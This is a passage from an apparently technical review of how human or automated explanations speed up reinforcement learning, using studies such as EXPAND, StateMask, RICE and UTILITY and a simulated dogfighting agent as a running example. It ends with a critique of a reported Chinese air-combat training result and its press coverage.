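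| 80 feet per second | 11,000 feet | Good |

Suppose a pilot marks an agent's approaches as good or bad, and all the bad ones were fast and low while all the good ones were slow and high. The agent can't tell from these marks whether speed or altitude was the problem. If it wrongly learns to avoid low approaches instead of fast ones, it will overshoot the next time it meets an opponent at 12,000 feet. More marks will help only if they include a fast approach at high altitude or a slow one at low altitude. If the pilot adds "because you closed too fast", the agent can learn the right rule without those extra examples.

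A mark answers one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit of information. Naming the one input out of twelve that mattered adds at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a paper on language models, argues that learning from informative criticism is never harder than learning from a right-or-wrong reward, and that it can cut the number of attempts exponentially. For example, someone trying to open a four-digit combination lock may need 10,000 tries if they learn only whether it opened, but at most ten if they also learn which digits are wrong, because they can change all the wrong digits at once.

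The lock example is idealized, since its hints are always right and take no time to give. Pilots need time to explain their feedback, their reasons may be wrong, and the training program needs some way to use them.

### Marking what matters in a picture

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested reasons on agents that play simple video games from the screen image. Their method, EXPAND, repeats five steps:

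1. After every four games, the trainer watches a replay of the latest one.
2. The trainer marks actions as good or bad and draws boxes around the objects that matter, such as the cars ahead in a racing game.
3. The training program makes five copies of each marked image and blurs everything outside the boxes, by a different amount in each copy.
4. It trains the agent on the trainer's mark with the original image and with all five copies.
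5. It penalizes the agent if the values it gives to its actions change under the blur.

The marks act directly on the agent's values. If the trainer marks an action as good, the penalty is the gap between that action's value and the highest value. If the trainer marks the agent's favorite action *a* as bad, the penalty is

$$Q(s,a)-\Big(\max_{a'\neq a}Q(s,a')-0.05\Big)$$

In the invented review, pressing on has a value of 9 and the high yo-yo has a value of 8. Rating pressing on "bad" gives a penalty of 9 − 7.95 = 1.05, and training adjusts the two values until the high yo-yo has the higher one.

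The penalty in step 5 averages the change in value over all the blurred copies $s_i$ and all the possible actions:

$$L=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\big|Q(s,a)-Q(s_i,a)\big|$$

Here |*A*| is the number of actions. Suppose an agent gives an action a value of 9 in the original image but 6 when the clouds are blurred. The clouds must have affected its decision, so training reduces the difference.

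### What the boxes saved

Guan and colleagues used five tasks: a small taxi game, Pong, Asterix, the driving game Enduro and the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. In the main tests, software replaced the human trainer. Agents that could already play judged the actions, and handwritten code marked the relevant objects. Each method had five runs per task.

In the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND learned to play almost perfectly with 35% less practice. In Enduro it reached a score of 60 after 80,000 steps, while DQN-TAMER, which uses plain marks, needed 120,000. A cleaner comparison pits EXPAND against an agent that learned from marks in exactly the same way but without boxes. EXPAND clearly beat that agent on four tasks and only matched it on Montezuma's Revenge.

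Guan and colleagues report a saving of over 30% in human signals. The program asked for feedback at fixed intervals, so shorter training automatically meant fewer signals. The researchers also counted each mark as one signal, with or without boxes. If adding boxes made each signal take 50% longer, a trainer would save almost no time.

The researchers therefore ran a trial with people, in which three graduate students trained agents to play Enduro for up to 30 minutes. The students gave an average of 2,405 marks without boxes and 2,026 with them, only 16% fewer, and the agents trained with boxes still scored clearly higher. Drawing boxes was quick because software found and followed the cars and lanes, so the students mostly just removed the irrelevant ones. They probably made fewer separate judgments than these totals, since 2,405 marks in 30 minutes is more than one a second, and the program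 applied each key press to everything shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier.

This was a very small trial, with three runs per method. It shows that people can give reasons of this kind with little effort, but one careful student or one lucky run could explain much of the difference in scores.

### The same reasons used badly

Guan and colleagues also tried the boxes with two other training methods. One method trained a second network to predict which regions a person would mark, and hid the rest of the image from the agent. This helped in Pong but hurt performance in the more complex games.

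The other method produced a map of the agent's attention and penalized any mismatch with the trainer's boxes. It did not learn a usable policy on any of the five tasks. This is a serious negative result for interactive explanation, because many people would first try the same approach of correcting the agent's explanation and training the agent until its explanation matches the correction. Guan and colleagues suspect that matching the boxes conflicted with earning reward.

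Blurring or cropping the images without using the boxes didn't help either, and it lowered scores on some tasks. EXPAND's advantage therefore came from using the boxes to choose what to blur, not just from having more images.

### Saying what would have been better

A pilot can also explain a bad mark by describing what would have been good. In *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, Karalus and Lindner (2021) added two kinds of such remarks to TAMER, the method that picks the action it predicts a person will approve of. In the dogfight, the pilot could name a better action ("a high yo-yo would have been good here") or a situation in which the same action would have been good ("pressing on would have been good at half the speed").

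Either remark gives the training program a good example to pair with the bad one. The program also pushes the network's internal representations of the two examples apart, so the network learns to distinguish them.

All the feedback came from a simulated oracle, an agent that had already mastered the three tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and finding a goal in a grid. Naming a better action sped up learning even when the oracle gave feedback less often or gave some of it at random. Naming a better situation was less reliable. This method did poorly on some tasks and had trouble matching plain TAMER when the feedback was lower quality. The benefit was largest early in training and shrank as every version approached the best possible score, much like the benefit of reward shaping in Generals.io.

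The gain might come just from having two examples instead of one, so Karalus and Lindner also tested a correct example from an unrelated situation. It helped less than a relevant one, but that version also left out the step that pushes the examples apart, which may explain some of the difference.

Naming a better action is as much a correction as a reason. Karalus and Lindner's oracle was an expert, and each remark told the learner one of the expert's decisions. A pilot's remarks would help less when the pilot was wrong about the better action. Karalus and Lindner also didn't measure how much extra effort the remarks would take.

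### Questioning the agent and repairing its policy

In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) built a system in which a person and an agent give each other explanations. The agent plays a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* When something goes wrong, the person pauses the game and asks why the agent acted as it did, or why it didn't do something else. The answer lists the features that mattered most, the risk, the agent's short-term goal and how the alternative would have turned out.

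The person then edits that answer by choosing the features that should matter, a better action, and a goal, such as killing an enemy. The program sets up a small practice area that fits this description. The agent starts with the suggested action, then explores, and earns reward only for reaching the goal. After three successes, the program calculates a new policy and applies it in every situation that matches the chosen features. This takes 5 to 30 seconds.

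Thirteen people tested the system, none of them experts in reinforcement learning. The researchers had designed a level that made the agent fail in three places. Twelve participants got the agent to the end of the level, and eight made every change they wanted. Fixing the three failures took 24.67 minutes on average.

The researchers also tried to fix the faults by editing the reward. They trained eight new agents this way, taking three to seven hours each. Two still had all the faults, and the other six each had one left. However, those hours were computing time, so they aren't directly comparable with the 25 minutes of people's time.

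This study offers good evidence that people can repair a policy through such an interface, but weak evidence that the agent's explanations helped, because every participant could question the agent and no comparison group had to repair the policy without asking. Most participants preferred to ask only why the agent hadn't taken the action they had in mind. They also stressed that it was important to find the exact frame where the unwanted behavior began, which is again the problem of finding critical moments.

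A small comparison in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) suggests that asking questions doesn't always help. Participants tried to work out what triggered a certain behavior in a driving agent. Four of the five who watched selected clips got it right, compared with two of the eight who could query the agent. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

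### Learning from written criticism

Much of the newer work on feedback with reasons involves language models, which can process written criticism directly. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes two ways to use that criticism. A model can revise its answer or keep notes for the next attempt without changing its weights, or developers can use the criticism in training. Only training changes how the model responds when there is no criticism.

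Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had a small language model attempt a problem, read a critique and try again. Rewarding both attempts, the obvious approach, improved the second attempt on most tasks but hardly changed the first. A dogfighting agent trained this way might fly well only while an instructor is giving it feedback.

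Song and colleagues tested two remedies. The first trains the model to give its revised answer immediately, without seeing the critique. The second trains it to predict the critique. The table shows how often the model's first attempt was correct after training.

| Task | Reward only | Both attempts rewarded | Trained on revised answers | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
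| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The gains were very large on logic puzzles and shortest-path problems but only a few points in mathematics, where the test problems differed more from the training problems.

The researchers also directly tested whether reasons add anything to a verdict by replacing each critique with a single sentence telling the model whether its answer was correct. With the first remedy, the model learned much less from these verdicts than from full critiques, so the reasons clearly helped.

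The critiques came from a language model, though, not a person. The model had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner and could point out a specific error or suggest how to fix it, so some of the benefit may have come from an expert solving part of the problem. A pilot could offer similar expertise, but couldn't critique attempts throughout training as quickly as a program can.

### When a coincidence misleads the agent

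In the four approaches at the start of this section, the fast ones were also low. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) set up the same kind of coincidence for a simulated robot arm. The arm was supposed to handle the larger of two cubes, but within each training task the larger cube was always the same color. The test swapped the colors.

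The training program learned a reward from comparisons, each with a written reason such as "the cube is larger". It split its internal representation of each movement into a part related to the reason and a part unrelated to it, then trained the reward so that only the related part explained the preference.

In one task with swapped colors, a reward learned without reasons picked the right movement 60% of the time. Using the reasons as an extra training target raised this to 62%, while the split raised it to 82%. The split reached 78% even when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. Collecting more comparisons without reasons barely helped, because they all contained the same coincidence.

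With the original colors, every method was right at least 94% of the time, so a squadron that tested its agent only against familiar opponents could miss the benefit of giving reasons. In a larger experiment, however, a reward learned without reasons did better on one of the four tasks, by 91% to 86%. Programs generated all the preferences and reasons in these tests.

### Telling the person what to look at

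Two studies at MIT had people teach a robot that said what it was unsure about. In the first, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a mug. When the robot named a feature it was unsure about, such as distance from a laptop, before the new demonstrations, the reward it learned from them improved slightly. Without that explanation, the reward got slightly worse.

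However, only the version with explanations had the training program assume that people had focused on the named feature. The differences were no longer statistically significant when the researchers made this assumption for every version, and the version with explanations lost its improvement when they dropped the assumption. Most of the measured gain thus depended on telling the training program what each demonstration was meant to show. A pilot who flies a yo-yo to demonstrate speed control should say so, because the program can use that information.

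The second study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), used comparisons instead of demonstrations. Its 12 participants taught the robot more with ten comparisons when the robot told them which feature to focus on, and they reported a lower workload. In both studies the researchers made sure the robot named the right feature, but a real system might name the wrong one.

In simulations for the second study, when the robot was unsure about one feature, the benefit peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant raised the same problem and wasn't sure how much priority the named feature should get. Similarly, if a pilot keeps correcting closing speed, the agent could learn to avoid overshooting but never get close enough to shoot.

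### What would carry over to a dogfight

A dogfighting agent usually receives a list of numbers, so there is no image to blur. Developers can add random noise to the irrelevant numbers instead. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, did this for a robot arm with a 19-number state. A language model read an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and set $m_j$ to 1 for each number that mattered and 0 for the others. The program then disturbed each number in turn and added up the changes in the learned reward *r*:

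$$\sum_j (1-m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)})-r(s)\big|$$

Here $s^{(j)}$ is the state with noise added to number *j*. The factor is zero for numbers that matter, so the reward can depend on them freely. A model that received the same instructions as an ordinary input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations, on average, to match this method. The main tests used simulated demonstrations, but the method also outperformed the methods it was compared with on a real robot arm, using demonstrations from two experts.

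If a pilot said "you closed too fast", the program could add noise to the height and leave the distance and speeds unchanged. But the pilot may have left out height only because any pilot knows to avoid the ground. In the robot experiments, deleting the numbers that the language model had chosen as irrelevant worked poorly when it chose wrongly, while the penalty worked much better. Developers should therefore use the penalty, and only in situations like the one the pilot was discussing.

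Changing overlapping inputs one at a time could also create impossible fights, as can happen with Shapley values. It would be safer to move both aircraft up by the same amount and recalculate everything else.

Even then, reasons of this kind will probably speed up learning less in a dogfight than in a video game. Guan and colleagues' agents received four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, most of them irrelevant. A dogfighting agent might receive a dozen numbers, which its designers chose because they matter. The robot arm also had a short list of inputs, but it learned from as few as five demonstrations per instruction, whereas an agent that flies 20,000 rounds has many more chances to find out what matters.

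Naming a better action would suit an agent that picks from a short list of maneuvers, but for an agent that sets the controls directly, a high yo-yo isn't a single action. The Mario repairs are also hard to copy because they rely on each feature of the state having only a few possible values, such as seven for the distance to an enemy. The program could find every matching situation and replace the policy there, whereas a neural network that receives exact distances and angles would need retraining. An ordinary flight policy doesn't take text as input, so written criticism would first have to be converted, for example by a language model like the one that turned instructions into a list of relevant numbers.

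Some of the most useful reasons would be impossible to translate this way. In "Dive and Chase", the agent won largely because a safety rule forced its opponent to climb. A pilot who noticed this could explain it in one sentence, but the opponent's rule isn't among the agent's inputs, so there is no number to mark as important, and the developers would have to change the opponent instead.

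## Explanations used by the training program itself

In the experiments described so far, a person, or a program standing in for one, gave the agent reasons. Training software can also produce an explanation and use it without anyone reading it. The explanation is usually a list of critical moments. The training program can use this list to decide where the next practice rounds should start, much as a pilot could use it to decide where to pause the replay. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this automated policy refinement and distinguishes it from refinement with human feedback.

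### Scoring moments by prediction

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, score each moment by how much it helps to predict the result. Their program needs only recordings of rounds and their final rewards. It boils each step *t* down to a single number, $f_t$, that reflects how the step resembles others in the same round and in other rounds. It then predicts the final reward with a weighted sum:

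$$\hat y=\sum_t w_t f_t$$

Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the recorded results. The steps with the largest weights count as the most important.

The same weights apply to every round, but the decisive turn in a dogfight may come at 20 seconds in one round and at 70 in another. Guo and colleagues therefore add the steps that correlate with the heavily weighted ones in a particular round. They also describe a version that calculates separate weights for each round.

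A more basic problem is that a good predictor of the outcome may not be its cause. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE picked out the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. In the invented dogfight, an opponent aiming at the agent at 109 seconds would predict the loss almost perfectly, but the agent made its mistake at 60 seconds.

Guo and colleagues also used these scores to repair agents automatically. Their program replayed each lost game ten times with random actions at five consecutive critical steps, and saved any actions that turned the loss into a win. The agent used a saved action whenever it met almost the same situation. Over 500 test games, its win rate rose by 2.75 percentage points in Pong, and by 2.91 and 1.21 points in two games between simulated human figures. When the steps came from a different explanation method, the same repair lowered the win rate in Pong by 3.66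 points.

### Scoring moments by random actions

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests more directly whether a moment matters. It trains a second network, called the mask, that either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one. The mask learns to randomize as many steps as possible without changing the agent's average final reward, so the steps it leaves alone are the critical ones.

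In Pong, for example, the agent can move at random while the ball flies toward its opponent, but a random move as the ball comes back will probably lose the point. Across ten games, the masked agents' mean rewards differed from the originals' by about 5% on average and 15% at most.

To compare explanations, researchers randomize the agent's actions during the stretch that each explanation rates as most important. They then let the agent finish the round and calculate a fidelity score:

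$$\log\frac{d}{d_{\max}}-\log\frac{l}{L}$$

Here *d* is the change in reward, $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change, *l* is the length of the stretch and *L* is the length of the round. Suppose that randomizing 5% of a round turns a clear win into a clear loss. The score is then 0 − log 0.05, or about 3.0. If it took randomizing half the round to change the result that much, the score would be 0.7.

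StateMask scored higher than EDGE and two other methods on all ten games, and its lead over EDGE was especially large in long, complicated games. However, the test favors StateMask because it uses random actions to check explanations, and StateMask also uses random actions to produce them.

Random actions would need care in a dogfight because, at 50 decisions a second, one random stick movement lasts only a fiftieth of a second and would hardly affect the result at any point. The method would probably work better for an agent like Han and colleagues' dogfighter, which commits to a named maneuver for a full second. StateMask can also miss two important moments in the same round if their effects on the result cancel out.

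### Starting practice at the critical moment

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, use a mask to choose starting positions for an agent that has stopped improving. Their program repeats four steps:

1. It decides at random whether the next practice round will start normally or at a critical moment.
2. For a critical start, the original agent flies a round, the mask picks out the most important step, and the simulator returns to that point.
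3. The agent continues from there and earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.
4. An ordinary training update changes the policy.

To calculate the bonus, one fixed network turns each situation into arbitrary numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The second network predicts badly in situations the agent has rarely visited, so its error can serve as the bonus. The error, and therefore the bonus, shrinks as the agent explores.

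The starting positions follow a mixed distribution:

$$\mu(s)=\beta\,d(s)+(1-\beta)\,\rho(s)$$

Here ρ describes the normal starting positions, *d* describes the critical moments, and β is the share of rounds that start at a critical moment.

Suppose an agent keeps losing dogfights at one turn, 60 seconds into the fight, and only one normal round in ten reaches that turn. In 1,000 normal rounds, the agent practices the turn 100 times. With β = 0.25, 250 of the 1,000 rounds start at the turn and 75 of the other 750 reach it, for 325 attempts in total. Each of the 250 also skips the first 60 seconds, or 3,000 decisions at 50 a second. The 750 normal rounds keep the agent in practice at everything else. A pilot who asked for more fast approaches would be asking for much the same change, but here the mask determines which situation the agent practices more.

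Cheng and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee. It limits how far the refined agent can fall short of the best possible policy:

$$\text{shortfall}\le\frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

In this formula, *d*\*(*s*) is the share of time the best policy spends in situation *s*, with later moments counting for less, and ε measures how much the agent could still gain by changing single actions. The guarantee is weak if the best policy often visits a situation where practice rarely starts. It is also very loose, because ε is multiplied by 10,000 when γ = 0.99. The researchers argue that starting positions chosen using explanations give a tighter limit than random ones, but they must assume that a better policy always covers the best policy's situations at least as well. They check this assumption only in a two-state example, so the experiments are more persuasive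 than the theory.

### Explained moments against random ones

RICE could help simply because the agent practices from more varied positions and explores more. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) shows that changing only the situations agents train on can speed up learning without any explanations. Its agents learned faster when they returned to their normal starting position at random times during training.

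Cheng and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the program picked its "critical" moments at random from the situations the agent had visited. Everything else stayed the same, including the exploration bonus. The table shows average final scores on two tasks. In the first, a simulated car must cross traffic and reach its destination. In the second, Hopper, a one-legged robot must hop forward without falling.

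| Training after the agent stopped improving | Driving | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.30 | 3,559 |
| Ordinary further training | 13.37 | 3,639 |
| RICE with random moments | 11.72 | 3,649 |
| RICE with explained moments | 17.03 | 3,664 |

In driving, training with the explained moments led to scores 5.3 points higher than training with random ones, a gap about three times the standard deviation of either group's scores. Training with random moments did no better than ordinary further training, so varied practice and exploration can't account for the gain.

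In Hopper, the lead over random moments was only 15 points, or 0.4%, which is smaller than the standard deviations of 39 and 21. Ordinary further training produced three-quarters of the total improvement. The differences were also small on two other locomotion tasks and a robot-arm task. However, when Cheng and colleagues tried two other explanation methods on all four tasks, the mask ranked first and random moments last every time, which would be unlikely if the choice of moments made no difference. They also report larger advantages on sparse-reward versions of the locomotion tasks, which are closer to learning from wins and losses.

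Final scores do not reflect the extra training the explanation requires. For the driving task, training the mask took 2.4 million simulated steps and almost 25 hours. A fair comparison would give ordinary training the same number of extra steps. Likewise, any claim that an agent needed fewer rounds should include the rounds used to train the explanation software.

### When all practice starts from critical moments

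Retraining agents by starting every round at the critical moment has had mixed results. The StateMask team saw small gains, such as 1.87 percentage points in Pong. When Cheng and colleagues tried it on the driving task, the agent's score fell from 10.30 before further training to 7.62.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the low score to overfitting: the agent gets better at the moments it practices and worse at the rest of the task. A dogfighting agent that always started 60 seconds into the fight could learn to handle the fast approach but forget how to get behind its opponent in the first place. The lack of an exploration bonus in this version may also have lowered the score. But Cheng and colleagues also varied the share of training runs that started at critical moments. Performance was low at 0% and 100%, and usually best at 25% or 50%.

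### When the first agent is poor

RICE needs an agent that already reaches most of the situations a good policy would visit. Cheng and colleagues tested it on Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Their first agent was still stuck near its starting point after a million training steps, so the mask could not identify anything useful, and RICE did no better than the exploration bonus alone.

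RICE improves an agent that is already trained, so we can infer little from its results about how fast an agent would learn from scratch. An untrained dogfighting agent that flies into the ground after ten seconds never reaches the turn that decides a good fight.

### Moments that matter but need no practice

An agent may already handle a critical moment perfectly, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that practice there is largely wasted. The problem is worse than they suggest because of how their mask measures importance. They say it approximates the value of the agent's action minus the average value of all the actions it could have taken. A good decision therefore gets a high score, and a blunder can get a low one because a random action would have been no worse.

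Liu and Zhu (2025), in *UTILITY*, instead look for mistakes by subtracting the value of the agent's action from the value of the best one available. The table applies both measures to the invented dogfight, using made-up values for the average results of many simulated restarts.

| Moment | Agent's action | Average action | Best action | Importance | Size of mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s: presses on | 2 | 5 | 8 | −3 | 6 |
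| 88 s: turns hard | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The importance measure would start practice at 88 seconds, where the agent has nothing to learn, and miss the mistake at 60 seconds. The original StateMask is less prone to this problem because it counts any change in the result, including an improvement. RICE uses a simpler mask that trains about 17% faster but relies on the assumption that a random action is never better on average than the agent's own. The StateMask team had tested a similar shortcut and found it gave less faithful explanations for poorly trained agents.

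The mask can still find mistakes in practice. In one of Cheng and colleagues' driving examples, the car crossed two lanes into the path of another car and crashed. The mask rated the lane change, rather than the crash, as the most important step. After further training, the car took another route and arrived safely. Pilots look for root causes like the lane change in a debrief, although the researchers chose this example.

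Cheng and colleagues suggest filtering out moments the agent has mastered by checking whether its value estimates still change there (the quantity δ in Q-learning). Newer work on language models offers two other tests. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) calls a state critical if changing the policy there would improve performance the most, and measures how far an improved policy departs from the old one. The hard turn at 88 seconds would score zero because the policy there needs no change. *CARL* (2025) starts extra practice where the agent is most unsure what to do, and trains only on its actions there. This skips what the agent has mastered, but would also skip mistakes it makes confidently, such as pressing on every time.

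### How RICE does in other teams' tests

Liu and Zhu compared RICE with methods that use no explanation. They tested the methods on four locomotion tasks in which the agent received its reward only once every 20 steps. Self-imitation trains the agent to repeat its best past decisions, while a learned reward adds a second, more frequent reward that the training program learns. The table shows average scores over five runs.

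| Task | Before | RICE | Self-imitation | Learned reward | UTILITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 383 | 456 | 510 | 548 | 716 |
| Hopper | 193 | 233 | 263 | 247 | 318 |
| Walker2d | 135 | 177 | 172 | 205 | 243 |
| Ant | 68 | 77 | 81 | 78 | 106 |

RICE improved the agent on all four tasks, by 13% to 32%. But self-imitation did better than RICE on three of them, and the learned reward did better on all four, though its lead on Ant was negligible. In Cheng and colleagues' own tests, RICE had beaten self-imitation on all three locomotion tasks and the robot-arm task. The ranking seems to depend on the tasks, the rewards and perhaps who sets up the methods.

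UTILITY, which came first, uses two explanations: the list of mistakes, which the agent learns to avoid, and an estimate of the reward the agent behaves as if it were pursuing. The program compares this estimate with the true reward and adjusts the training reward to correct the difference. Most of the gain came from the adjusted reward. Liu and Zhu write that avoiding the listed mistakes was enough to beat RICE, but in their figures that version was slightly behind RICE on all four tasks. These results don't show that looking for mistakes works better than looking for important moments, though it makes sense in theory. The two methods also use their lists differently, UTILITY to forbid actions and RICE to provide practice.

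Tan, Yan and Yang (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, also tested RICE. They found no gain in Pong and modest gains in locomotion tasks, such as from 3,572 to 3,756 in Hopper. In their own method, the language model GPT-4o reads a description of each round, picks the critical moments, suggests better actions and scores the agent's behavior. This raised the Hopper score to 3,987 and the average Pong score from 0.3 to 0.8.

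Tan and colleagues swapped parts of the two methods to see what helped. With the language model's scores as an extra reward, the Hopper agent reached 3,891 when the model picked the moments and 3,802 when StateMask did. With the model's moments and an exploration bonus, the agent reached 3,789. Both the choice of moments and the advice about them seemed to help, but the standard deviations were about 70, so the differences are uncertain. They didn't test random moments, so it's unclear how much any sensible advice would have helped at arbitrary points in the round.

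Some of this work may carry over to formations of aircraft. *MAGIC-MASK* extends StateMask to teams whose members share the states they have already tested, so that their teammates can explore different ones. The paper reports faster learning in simulated highway traffic and football.

### Separating the software's contribution from the pilot's

RICE can work without anyone understanding the explanation. If a squadron used similar software and also held debriefs, the pilots might get credit for an improvement in the agent that came from the automatic practice. A gain from "explainable" training is therefore not evidence that a person's understanding caused it.

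People can add ideas that an explanation does not supply, as in an example from Guo and colleagues. A simulated runner kept losing to an opponent that deliberately fell over in front of it. EDGE gave those moments the most weight in the games the runner lost, and much less in the games it won. The researchers guessed that seeing the opponent confused the runner, so they hid the opponent from it at those moments, and its win rate rose by 35 percentage points. The same change raised the win rate by only 9 to 25 points when other explanation methods chose the moments, so the explanation mattered too.

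To measure the two contributions in air combat, developers could start with one trained agent and continue training four copies of it:

1. The first gets ordinary training, with extra rounds to match those that the explanation software used.
2. The second also practices from random moments.
3. The third practices from moments that the software picks.
4. The fourth practices from moments that a pilot picks after reading the software's explanation.

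The difference between the second and third copies would measure the value of the software's choices, and the difference between the third and fourth would measure what the pilot added. A fifth copy, for which the pilot picked moments from the replay alone, would show whether the explanation helped the pilot choose.

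## The reported gain in simulated dogfights, and how far it can be trusted

The claim that explanations speed up a dogfighting agent comes from a team led by Zhang Dong, an associate professor of aeronautics at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. News sites reported it in May 2024, and the paper appeared in a September issue of a Chinese aeronautics journal. *Decision-making method for air combat maneuver based on explainable reinforcement learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that explains a drone's maneuvers and then uses the explanations to change its training.

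### What the researchers built

The abstract and the reference list give the method in outline:

1. The researchers build a "strategy-level" model to explain the agent's behavior, and a dynamic Bayesian network to recognize the intention behind each maneuver.
2. They calculate how important each decision was and how probable each intention was.
3. They combine the two into an account of what the drone was trying to do.
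4. The reward and the training strategy change in response, and the researchers test the result in simulation.

In the invented dogfight, the importance scores might be high for the approach at 60 seconds, and the network might label it "attack, 85%". Developers who wanted the agent to protect its position there could raise the penalty for overshooting and add practice at fast approaches. The new agent would train on a different reward from the old one.

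The model that explains the agent's behavior in step 1 is less certain, but EDGE, the program that scores moments by how well they predict the result, seems the likelier choice. Yang and colleagues cite it next to a paper on additive Gaussian processes, the statistical technique EDGE relies on, and they would hardly need that second reference if they were mentioning EDGE only in passing. EDGE would also supply the importance scores for step 2. But they also cite work by Topin and Veloso on "policy-level" explanations, and the Chinese word 策略 can mean either "policy" or "strategy". Only the full Chinese text could confirm which model they used.

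### Who corrected the agent

The news reports focus on the role of pilots. Inquirer Tech's *Chinese air combat AI can explain its actions* (2024) describes an experienced pilot pinpointing the AI's errors so that it avoids similar ones. CryptoPolitan's *China Solves 'Black Box' Problem in Military AI* (2024) says pilots analyze the AI's decisions in detail after a fight. According to iHLS's *No More Blackbox*, the system explains each instruction it sends to the flight controller in simple language, data and charts, and pilots can "talk" with it.

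Both iHLS and Inquirer Tech credit the South China Morning Post, which published Chen's *Breaking the black box*, so these reports don't confirm one another. They also mostly describe what a pilot can do with the system, not what pilots did in the experiment.

The abstract doesn't mention pilots or identify who changed the reward. The developers may have read the explanations and rewritten the reward, a program may have adjusted it automatically, or pilots may have told the developers what to fix. The first is most likely, because the abstract would probably have mentioned an automatic method or a group of pilots as a selling point. If so, the result is evidence that explanations help developers design rewards, but not evidence about pilot feedback.

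The two well-known figures also come from the press. According to iHLS, the researchers said their AI reached an "almost perfect win rate" after 20,000 rounds of training, while a traditional black-box AI reached 90% after 50,000. The abstract contains neither a win rate nor a number of rounds, so iHLS remains the source for both figures until someone checks them against the full paper.

### Two win rates at two different times

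The two agents had reached different win rates, so dividing 50,000 by 20,000 doesn't show that explanations make training 2.5 times as fast. The table shows three invented learning curves. Both black-box curves fit the reported figures.

| Rounds flown | Agent with explanations | Black-box agent that learns slowly | Black-box agent that stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60% | 30% | 75% |
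| 10,000 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 20,000 | 99% | 70% | 90% |
| 50,000 | – | 90% | 90% |

The slow learner needs five times as many rounds as the agent with explanations to reach 90%. The agent that stops improving reaches 90% as quickly as the agent with explanations, so in that case explanations would raise the final win rate without speeding up learning. The difference would matter to a squadron because a slow learner only needs more computing time, while an agent that has stopped improving needs a different kind of training.

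The other agent had already passed a 90% win rate by 20,000 rounds. If the black-box agent first reached 90% at 50,000 rounds, the other agent got there at least 2.5 times as fast. But if 50,000 was just where the researchers stopped, the figures don't give a minimum speed-up. Publishing the full learning curves for both agents would show which is the case.

The gap between the win rates may also be larger than it looks. On the Elo scale, an agent that wins 90% of its fights is about 380 points stronger than its opponent, and one that wins 99% is about 800 points stronger. By that measure, the step from 90% to 99% is slightly bigger than the step from an even match to 90%. But the Elo scale is based on the assumption that a higher win rate reflects general strength, and an agent can also win 99% of its fights by exploiting one opponent's weakness.

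### A better reward could produce the same gain

According to the abstract, the reward and the training strategy both changed, so the agent with explanations differed from the black-box agent in at least two ways that can improve performance by themselves.

Other work from the same university shows how much these choices matter. *Tactical intent-driven autonomous air combat behavior generation method* derives rewards from the intentions behind pilots' decisions, and its agents behave differently depending on the intention they are given. *Air combat intelligent decision-making method based on self-play and deep reinforcement learning* (2024) builds pilots' knowledge into the agent's inputs, actions and reward, then trains it by self-play, without anyone having to explain the agent's decisions. That agent won over 70% of fights against one trained without self-play, and developed looping tactics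 similar to those of human pilots.

Developers can also find a bad reward by watching how agents behave. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Brazilian researchers first rewarded each aircraft for its own success, such as getting closer to an opponent. The agents pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. When the researchers rewarded the team as a whole instead, cooperative tactics emerged. They note that this was an informal test, not a controlled comparison. The process followed the same sequence as the Xi'an method, but with ordinary observation in place of an explanation.

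The quality of the black-box agent's original reward also matters. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Research on the Reward Design Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that most reward designs in air combat rely on subjective judgment. If the first attempt was poor, almost any second attempt might look impressive beside it. A fair comparison would give the black-box agent's developers the same number of hours and attempts to improve its reward, using only replays and win rates.

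### Rounds flown before the count began

Somebody must train a first version of the agent, record its fights and use software to explain its decisions before anyone can correct the reward. It is unclear whether the 20,000 rounds include that work.

Suppose the researchers trained a black-box agent for 50,000 rounds, studied it, fixed the reward and trained a new agent for 20,000. The new agent needed fewer rounds than the first, but the whole process took 70,000. If they instead stopped the first agent after 5,000 rounds, corrected it and trained it for another 15,000, the whole process would take 20,000, which would be a much stronger result.

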